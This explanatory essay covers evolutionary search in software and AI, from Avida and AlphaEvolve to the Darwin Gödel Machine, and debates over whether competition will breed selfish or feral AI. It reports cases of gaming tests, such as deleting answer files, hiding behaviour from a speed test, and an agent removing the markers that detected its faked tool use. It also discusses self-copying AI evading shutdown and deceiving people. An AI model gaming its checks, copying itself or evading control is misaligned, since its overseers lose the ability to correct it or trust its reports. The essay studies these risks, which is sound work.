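GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving it, with more offspring for versions that pass more tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each version's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and with the files missing, the tests gave every version full marks.

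In the other case, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his organisms from copying any faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while, then started rising again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they met those inputs.

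Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to perform their speed-boosting operations at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and could still copy quickly afterwards. He finally succeeded by monitoring the organisms in their normal environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

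These organisms were not aware of the test. His filter removed the mutants that looked fast, so the only fast ones left were those that looked slow in the test. Lehman and colleagues selected the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. They think mistakes of this general kind are probably the most common surprise in the field. In several cases, including these two, the researchers noticed the problem and fixed the test. In another, physicists corrected their model of the forces between carbon atoms, but evolution then exploited a second error in it, and they ended the collaboration.

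### Why new forms stop appearing

Digital evolution can produce new forms for a while, but it tends to stop changing much. In Ray's longest runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. The communities then shifted abruptly to programs of 400 to 800 instructions, and Ray never saw them shift to a substantially different range of sizes after that. When he favoured large programs, one lineage grew beyond 23,000 instructions, but a longer program is not necessarily more capable.

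In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues compared the long-term output of several artificial-life systems with the fossil record. Adaptive novelty kept building up only in the fossil record.

The simulated worlds are probably part of the reason. Avida rewarded nine operations, and the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced was performing all nine by step 306 of 344. After that, it could gain fitness only by copying itself more efficiently. In nature, a new organism also creates opportunities for others, as trees do for climbers, nest-builders and wood-eating beetles. This happened to some extent in Tierra, where parasites created an opportunity for programs that exploited them, but programs there could interact only by using one another's code and competing for memory.

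Copying errors can also limit the length of evolving programs. Ray's programs made about one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, between 3% and 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with 27% to 55% for an 800-instruction program. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their programs grew to more than 700 instructions, and he suspected the programs could no longer copy themselves accurately.

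The runs were also tiny by biological standards. A population of 3,600 over 16,000 generations has fewer than 60 million births, while a single millilitre of bacterial culture can hold a billion cells. A larger world might produce new forms for longer, but nobody has shown that size alone would be enough. The stalls are good evidence that a system that copies with errors will not necessarily keep producing new forms indefinitely, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a much richer environment.

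### Evolving neural networks

Engineers have used evolutionary search on neural networks since the 1980s, a practice called neuroevolution. It has sometimes produced odd results. For a five-in-a-row tournament at the University of Texas in 1997, one student evolved a network that won many games by playing an extremely distant move. The opposing programs expanded the board they held in memory to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

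In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that evolved a network's wiring along with its connection strengths. In 2017 OpenAI showed that evolution strategies, a form of search described below, could compete with reinforcement learning at some video games and simulated walking tasks. But gradients remained the standard way to train large networks.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), by Xin Qiu, Miikkulainen and colleagues, applied this search to language models with up to eight billion parameters. The method makes a set of copies of a trained model, adding small random changes to every parameter of each copy. It scores the copies on a task, then moves the original's parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. It repeats this process without calculating a gradient.

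Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more to train networks with only a few million parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. Their main test was a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies did better than two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model tested.

This is surprising, because 30 random changes can explore only a hundred-millionth of the independent directions in which a three-billion-parameter model can change. The likely explanation is that only a few directions matter for such a task, as in the example of a system whose performance depends on ten of its million parameters. Gradient training had already given the model nearly everything required for it.

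The variation in this experiment was blind, but people chose the task and the scoring. The result shows that random changes can adjust a trained model with little compute, but not that they could train one from scratch. A puzzle with an exact answer is also unusually easy to score.

### AlphaEvolve

Other recent systems have replaced random mutation with a language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A user provides a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system picks an earlier program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, including some other programs as examples. It then runs the altered program and stores it with its score, so that better programs can become the parents of later ones.

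In this system, the model's proposals are directed variation. The model is trained on a great deal of code and mathematics and is given the scores of previous attempts, so the changes it suggests have a reasonable chance of working. The evaluator can identify better programs without this knowledge, and it discards the model's mistakes however convincing they look.

The system tackled more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, when the record was 592. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. Finding this method took 15 successive changes to the search program.

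To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on two of the problems, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes. Other versions gave the model no background information about the problem or used only a small model. Each removal made the average result of three runs significantly worse.

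Selection therefore adds something that repeated requests to a language model do not provide. But the researchers did not test selection with random mutations in place of the model, so the experiment does not show how much the directed variation contributed. An indirect comparison suggests that it contributed a great deal. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used smaller language models, needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. Traditional methods that mutate programs at random typically waste most of their trials on code that doesn't run.

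Mathematicians have continued to use the system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model, which takes a lot of computation to run, can design a search strategy that a computer then runs many times with little computation. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about how fast the work of multiplying two grids must grow as the grids get larger. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that takes about five hours to calculate an upper bound on that growth, and each new version started from the best solution its parent had found. The mathematicians then recalculated the result in exact arithmetic, because a search that rewards low numbers could also have favoured rounding errors.

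Others have built similar open-source systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares one of them with two others under the same budget, and reports that it performs well for its cost when using openly available language models. The approach therefore does not depend on Google's own models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for people to use, the Darwin Gödel Machine, described by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, improves the program that makes the improvements. That program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score, and gives it records of tasks it failed. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive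 if it still works.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two tests: SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from public software projects, and Polyglot, which uses programming exercises in several languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun trying several solutions before choosing one. For comparison, the researchers ran one version in which the original agent made all the changes, and another that kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Both finished with lower scores. The archive helped because some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, much as a harmful mutation was one of the steps that led to EQU in Avida.

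A language model proposed every change after studying specific failures, so the variation was directed. The choice of path was blind because nobody knew in advance which mediocre agents would have excellent descendants, so the archive kept many of them. The gains were large, but they came from improving the tools around a fixed model. Newer language models soon scored well above 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler tools, so people could have obtained the same improvement by waiting for them.

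Researchers disagree about what kind of evolution this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term evolvable AI for systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They think current techniques, and the Darwin Gödel Machine in particular, are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, partly because that system uses open-ended search and improves its own ability to write code.

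The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people chose both tests and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces on its own outside the experiment. This is part of a wider dispute about whether evolving AI systems would become selfish.

Boudry is right about the experiment as it stands. An agent that rewrites its own code is still under a breeder's control if it cannot decide which agents are copied. But that control depends on how well the test measures what the breeder wants. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer faking tool use. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect the faking. This is much the same trick as deleting the answer files, and it is a step away from what the breeders wanted,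 though it does not turn the experiment into an ecosystem.

### Whether evolution is speeding up AI development

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The system found a better way to divide a large calculation into pieces, which made that part of the training program 23% faster on average than the version Google's experts had written. Overall training time fell by 1%. According to Novikov and colleagues, the search took days, while engineers would have needed months.

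The two percentages imply that this calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than about 5%. If better algorithms triple the efficiency of training every year, as Astral Codex Ten's figures suggest, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. It would take 69 such savings, each on top of the last, to halve the training time.

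AlphaEvolve also wrote a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. It sped up one version of a key step in running language models by 32%. It simplified a circuit in a future chip, though other design software independently found the same improvement. All these figures come from Google, which has an interest in good results, but the company had already put the training improvement and the job-assignment rule to use.

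Google Cloud claims that AlphaEvolve had a much larger effect for a customer, the payments company Klarna, doubling its training speed. Code that has had less expert attention has more room for improvement, so this is weak evidence about gains at the leading laboratories.

Evolutionary search is therefore already part of recursive self-improvement, but its published contribution to model training is small. It also works only where a computer can score each attempt, which Novikov and colleagues call a limitation because it excludes tasks that require manual experiments. It can help with AI research when a computer can score the results in minutes or hours, but long training runs remain a bottleneck.

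These results also do not show that blind evolution can rival design, because the most productive systems combine selection with a language model that can already write good code. AlphaEvolve's results are all consistent with the view that random mutation is hopelessly slow. They show that selection is still useful when an intelligent designer proposes the changes.

### What a sandbox leaves out

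All these experiments took place in sandboxes, isolated environments that the researchers controlled. Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that has exhibited Tierra, describes Tierra's virtual computer as "effectively a containment facility". Ray chose this design partly for safety. He warned that programs able to evolve on real computers could be hard to get rid of because they would keep changing.

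Experiments in a sandbox can show that an outcome is possible. Tierra's parasites show that exploitation requires neither intelligence nor malice, and Müller and colleagues can reasonably cite such experiments as evidence that uncontrolled copying tends to produce cheating and parasitism. But we cannot infer from them how likely or how fast this would be elsewhere. Ray gave his programs memory, processor time and permission to run each other's code. An AI system copying itself across the internet would have to obtain expensive hardware and get past security software while people tried to shut it down. These obstacles might stop it entirely, but if they stopped only some of the copies, they would favour those best at evading them.

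Another reason Ray gave for using a virtual computer was that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve. Almost any random change breaks the program, so he designed a more forgiving language. Language models have made this obstacle much smaller. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, they repeatedly altered ordinary software and often improved it. A self-copying program with access to such a model would no longer have to rely on random errors to produce useful variants. It would still need computing power and the freedom to copy itself, which the researchers controlled in all of these experiments.

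## Arguments over whether competition will make AI selfish

The researchers who ran these experiments decided which programs could copy themselves. Outside them, companies, governments and customers decide which AI systems to build, buy and copy, and they compete with one another. In 2023 Hendrycks argued that this competition amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems, even if nobody intends to make them.

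Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. In one of his examples, a male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, which makes their mother ready to mate again sooner. Genes for killing the cubs would spread faster than genes for sparing them, whether or not the lions understand why.

### Hendrycks's argument

The argument starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because an army, an accountant and an advertising agency want different things from them. They inherit traits, because developers reuse code, data and parameters from earlier systems and imitate their competitors. They also differ in how widely people adopt and copy them. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with new websites. Microsoft retired it in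 2022, and its replacement uses the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival browser.

Competition then pushes people to hand over decisions to AI. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, checking every advertisement looks like a waste of money, so the company lets the AI plan whole campaigns. Eventually the AI controls a bank account and can hire and fire staff. Companies that give their AI less control fall behind, and he expects countries and their armies to face the same pressure.

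The last step is that selection favours harmful traits. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and occasionally more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as a useful one. And a firm will probably keep an AI longer if it is built so deeply into daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance.

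Evolution sometimes produces altruism too, mainly towards relatives or partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that this will protect people. Even a selfish person depends on others, but an AI that outperformed humans at everything would gain little from cooperating with them.

He also expects this to happen quickly, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. New generations of the leading models arrive far more slowly. If companies released one every six months, a variant with the 10% advantage in the earlier example would take 24 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. Customised versions and written instructions change much faster, so any selection of this kind should appear in them first.

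Hendrycks proposes designing the motives of AI agents carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. He doesn't think careful developers can solve the problem alone, because others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs. Unprecedented global coordination could stop the selection by ending the competition, though he gives no reason to expect it.

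The first premise is hard to dispute. The conclusion is weaker because "selfish" covers so many kinds of behavior. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. Tractors would also be selfish by that standard, since they spread by replacing farm workers, but they did not resist being switched off. Evidence that AI will displace workers is therefore not evidence that it will fight for control.

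### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think we can infer little from this about which traits will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which populations resemble a textbook case of natural selection to different degrees along several dimensions. The first four rows of the table are dimensions Godfrey-Smith uses, and the last two are ones Boudry and Friederich consider especially important for AI.

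| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect, unless someone changes the copy |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, produce offspring | No clear equivalent |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Similar designs tend to have similar fitness | Developers can jump to a very different design |
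| Dependence of success on intrinsic features | Strong | Weaker, since price and marketing also matter |
| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Also between competitors |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | People propose most changes and choose what to keep |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important, and within it they put more weight on who does the selecting than on where the variation comes from. Dog breeders have long killed dogs that bit people, or at least stopped them from breeding. This satisfies Lewontin's conditions perfectly, and it has made many breeds meek and obedient. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant, which is fair when asking whether a population will evolve, but the difference matters a great deal to whether the population will become dangerous.

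A population is domesticated, in their sense, if humans control its reproduction. Current AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. But a domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as proof that selection needs no biology, and the same equation can show what he and his critics disagree about. If z is some trait of an AI system, w is the number of copies the system leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population, then

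Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term on the right is the effect of selection. It is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average difference between systems and their copies, including any changes that developers make.

Suppose half the AI agents in use will bend rules to get results, and these leave an average of 1.2 copies each while the others leave one. Selection alone raises the share of rule-benders from 50% to 54.5%. If developers also find and retrain one in ten of the rule-bending copies, the share falls to 49.1%. Hendrycks expects selection to outweigh correction because competition discourages correction. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to correct such traits and also to stop copying systems that show them, in which case selection would reduce the share of rule-benders.

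An intelligent AI might spoil this by working out which traits the breeders want and faking them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with something to hide must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. To count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. But a faulty test can favour concealment before there is any intention to conceal. Ofria's digital organisms had no motives, yet his test left him with ones that copied themselves fast and only looked slow.

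Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision. If such systems also varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to resist control and fight to survive. They mention a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots battle inside it for control of the factory that makes new robots. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether competition in an ordinary market is anything like this.

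### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar view by looking at how developers make AI systems. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he points out that evolution acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so all of an animal's other abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction.

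In machine learning, training keeps the parameter values that reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of this selection depends on whether an individual system kept itself running. Often there is no lasting individual, because a single product may call on dozens of models for a few moments each. Drexler concludes that AI systems do not by default acquire a basic drive to survive.

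He accepts that they can behave as if they had one. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live, and some kinds of training or deployment could encourage self-preservation. But he thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than an animal's basic drives. He worries more about AI systems that are too good at pleasing people, as some social media feeds already are.

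Drexler is right about the training process, but selection also happens after it. Companies reuse the procedures that produced their most successful products. If one procedure makes models that customers find hard to give up, that procedure will spread, and so will the trait. No individual model has to last for this to happen, just as a gene can spread even though every body that carries it dies.

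Drexler also says that the burden of proof is heavier for those who think capable AI is inherently dangerous. They must show that all of it would be dangerous, whereas he needs to show only that some designs remain controllable. This is an argument against the claim that safe AI is impossible. It does not answer Hendrycks, who thinks that people could build safe systems but that other systems would outcompete them.

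### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that present trends may soon produce AI capable of Darwinian evolution. They think domestication is a false comfort. They worry less about the breeder scenario than about its decay into an ecosystem scenario, in which selfish copying leads to cheating and manipulation.

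Cattle breeders select for traits such as the taste of the milk, which don't affect whether a cow can escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals stronger than themselves. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence should make AI better at deceiving people.

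Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess programs for decades, and that the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He is right that ability does not create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and finds security flaws has the skills it would need to escape. As such an agent improves, its developers depend more on its having no reason to use those skills that way.

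An organism can be dangerous without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolvable AI could do serious harm well before AI reaches human level. Such AI could also evolve faster than any virus, because it could pass on what it had learned and design its own improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might identify what it needs in order to spread, then find code that provides it.

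Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each attempt to delete a self-copying program removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare variant that starts as one copy in a thousand. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises tenfold with each attempt, so after three attempts the variant makes up about half of the survivors.

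However, if the copies don't multiply between attempts, only about two in a million would be left by then, so a population of 100,000 would probably be extinct. Imperfect control can work if it removes copies faster than they multiply and resistance has too little time to arise. Vaccination eliminated smallpox without reaching everyone. The analogy with antibiotics fits best when a program has already spread widely and copies itself quickly.

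Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be hard to eliminate, but expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses and security software have been in such a race for decades, and the results have not been catastrophic, even though some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is partly because most parasites need living hosts, so the comparison would be less reassuring for an AI that could run its own power stations and factories.

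A commenter on his essay offered a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because generations of breeding shaped their ancestors. Feral AI would likewise start with whatever docility its developers had instilled. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether docile copies spread as well as other copies.

### The exchange of July 2026

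Boudry sent PNAS a short version of his criticisms, titled *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry then responded in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues began with the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objected that rejecting a technology can also do great harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and he says the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people.

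The principle mentions cost-effective measures, so it already allows for costs. The demand to plan for the worst case goes further, and gives little guidance if some expert can imagine a catastrophe under every policy. Boudry accepts that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special caution. The two sides still disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and neither gives an estimate. Müller and colleagues point out that Hendrycks shares their "intuition", but a few researchers who reason from the same evolutionary premises are likely to agree.

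The reply also defended the claim that breeding can go wrong, arguing that developers can test what a complex AI system does but cannot fully inspect how it works, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepted this, adding that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already noted that opaque methods sometimes go wrong, as when breeders accidentally produced poisonous potatoes.

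A bad AI can do far more damage than a bad litter of puppies because it can be copied so many times. An AI that fails disastrously once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If people then used it a hundred million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. But this danger comes from copying a flaw that nobody found, and does not require AI to evolve towards selfishness.

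Müller and colleagues also said that deceptive AI agents could gain leverage over people, which might help them acquire the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry answered that a language model's lies only superficially resemble deception, just as its declarations of love only superficially resemble love. He argued that deception in biology serves the survival or reproduction of the deceiver's genes, whereas a language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

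This argument is persuasive about the motives of AI systems but not about how their traits spread. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them insincerely, and its maker therefore trains the next version to do the same, the flattery has helped that trait to reproduce. Boudry also wrote that AI systems want nothing beyond what their makers programmed, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them for anything. A reader replied that AI agents already pursue goals for increasingly long periods. An agent that keeps working for hours after one instruction is less passive than the tools Boudry describes, though it still has no drives of its own.

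In discussing how soon the danger might come, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this behavior, but thought it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry does not dispute the experiments in his essay, and he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

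The original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that wild selection had shaped for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. The authors replied that they had meant that all conceivable routes by which animal diseases reach humans were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes, and noted that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks feral AI will be just as hard to predict. If he is right, rules that target a few known routes will miss others, which is an argument for controlling the copying itself.

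### Measuring when AI can evolve

By the end of the exchange, both sides wanted to stop AI from copying itself without supervision. Müller and colleagues propose controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. In a press release, their institution calls for central control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

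Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until they can measure it. They propose checking every powerful AI agent for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with another model.
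- Rewards, benchmarks, popularity or survival favour some variants over others.
- It can act on the world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

Developers would have to record each system's lineage, including its instructions, memories, tools and training. They would not be allowed to release agents that rent their own cloud computers or deploy themselves. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

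These rules are useful, though few of them set a measurable threshold. Almost every commercial AI product meets the conditions for persistence, variation and selection, since companies update their products and drop those that sell badly. The first and last properties better distinguish a product that people breed from one that could breed by itself. A regulator would probably want to know how many copies an agent makes without permission, how long they last, and how often they make further copies. If each copy produces fewer than one successor on average, the lineage should die out.

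The proposal also depends on finding the developers and making them comply. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can alter and copy the model without registering it.

### Whether many breeders amount to blind selection

This is why Müller and colleagues had objected that Boudry and Friederich assumed central control. They wrote that if users, hobbyists, competitors and criminals all modify published models and choose which to keep, the result looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but an online platform may then favour whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may want an AI that gets past security filters.

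Boudry accepts that competition can do harm but denies that the selection is blind. Thousands of farmers and breeders created the crops and dogs of medieval Europe, each following their own preferences rather than a common plan. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dogs became both sheepdogs and lapdogs. When a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit.

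Blind selection requires that no agent foresees or chooses the result, so the same process can be deliberate for one result and blind for another. Suppose a million people each choose an AI companion they enjoy talking to, and the companions that discourage them from logging off keep the most users. Developers copy the popular ones without knowing why they are popular. Everyone involved made a deliberate choice, and users meant to select pleasant companions, but nobody chose a population of companions that make it hard to leave, so the selection for that trait was blind.

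Darwin recognised something similar, which he called unconscious selection. People who keep their best animals and eat the rest can change a breed over centuries without meaning to. Much human selection therefore falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and how closely it resembles blind selection varies from trait to trait.

Boudry's point about variety applies to traits on which people's tastes differ, but not to traits that help an AI spread regardless of what its users want, such as being cheap, persuasive or difficult to replace. Sheepdogs and lapdogs look very different, but both tolerate people, because every breeder had a reason to want that. Researchers could test for blind selection by looking for traits that become common in many kinds of AI systems even though no users or developers asked for them.

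Unlike nature, deliberate selectors can notice such a trait and change their criteria. Whether they do depends partly on what they would lose by changing them.

### Who selects the breeders

Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety because the market selected for ability over transparency. In 1997 Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable, but their makers do not fully understand them. Within days of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb.

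Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines lose passengers and pay compensation when their aircraft crash, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given AI companies strong reasons to improve alignment, since customers want models that follow instructions.

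These examples show that the outcome depends on who is harmed by failures. Passengers care about crashes because they are on board, and regulators can investigate each crash. A company that buys an AI to outwit its competitors may be happy with it while other people suffer the consequences. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well. Military competition has no group like passengers pushing for safety. Nuclear power stations became safer, but by the mid-1980s countries had also used nuclear technology to build more than 60,000 warheads.

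In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky accepted that companies compete, die and occasionally produce offshoots, but argued that selection among them is weak because they copy themselves too inexactly to evolve much. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, who cannot be copied. If a company barely resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can never accumulate more than about four generations of change.

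The same arithmetic applies to companies as to inherited knowledge. If selection adds one unit of improvement per generation and each offshoot inherits half of its parent's total, the improvement levels off at two units. A letter of DNA, with an error rate of one in a hundred million per generation, has a 99% chance of remaining unchanged after a million generations. This difference in copying accuracy is why market competition cannot build a company the way natural selection can build an eye.

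This argument limits the new practices that selection among companies can produce, but selection can still effectively favor some existing practices over others. If half the companies in an industry use a risky AI and half do not, one price war may eliminate the cautious half, without any company having descendants. Cautious companies can also foresee this and copy the risky practice before they go bankrupt.

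AI may weaken Yudkowsky's argument in another way, because software copies almost exactly. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that if a company stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new company and recruit new staff to work with it. The market would then favour companies whose AI systems were best at founding similar companies. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

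But near-perfect copying can also prevent evolution. Yudkowsky observed that the designers of self-copying nanodevices could encrypt their instructions so that any copying error produced junk. There would then be no working variants for selection to act on. The digital signatures that Rana and Singh want for AI agents could have a similar effect, as long as nobody inside or outside the company could run an altered copy.

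Competition may change what people select for even if companies never evolve in Yudkowsky's sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business, and a government that no longer depends on people's taxes has less reason to listen to them. People may then lose their influence over the institutions that decide which AI systems to build, even if each step is a sensible response to competition and no AI escapes or deceives anyone.

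The most serious objection to Boudry and Friederich's reassuring comparison with domestication is that breeders who must match their rivals can choose only among the options that keep them in business. This does not prove that AI will become selfish, because laws can change which options are profitable, as they did for airlines. Voters and consumers can demand such laws now, but they would have less power to do so later if Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are right.

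### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

All these arguments treat humans and AI as separate parties, one of which breeds, exploits or replaces the other. Rainey thinks the two could instead come to reproduce together. Evolution has combined separate organisms before. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

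Rainey had proposed the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Suppose every child received an AI device containing a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Families would differ in their combination of people and AI, children would inherit that combination, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others. These combinations would then meet Lewontin's conditions. A rule about what children inherit would be enough, without putting AI into human genes.

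Rainey describes two other routes. In the first, AI systems that never reproduce could still shape how people communicate and make decisions, creating conditions in which selection acts on people and AI together. He does not count this combination as a full evolutionary individual because it would not reproduce or pass on its traits as a unit. In the second, AI systems that copy themselves could form partnerships with people, as separate species sometimes do. These partnerships would need ways to keep either side from cheating.

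The family version would be extremely slow, because it could spread only as fast as people have children. AI designs would change beyond recognition many times before one combination could become common, and parents would probably want the newest system for their children instead of a copy of their own. The business version could spread much faster, since a successful company can open new branches every year.

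Rainey's proposal is speculative, and he does not claim that such a unit exists. The proposal does show that cooperation would not necessarily leave people in charge. Once selection acts on a combined unit, it does not matter which partner created the other. The ancestors of mitochondria lived independently, but mitochondria have since lost most of their genes and cannot survive outside the cell. Rainey thinks humans could end up in the same position, essential to the whole but controlled by the AI they made.

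## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

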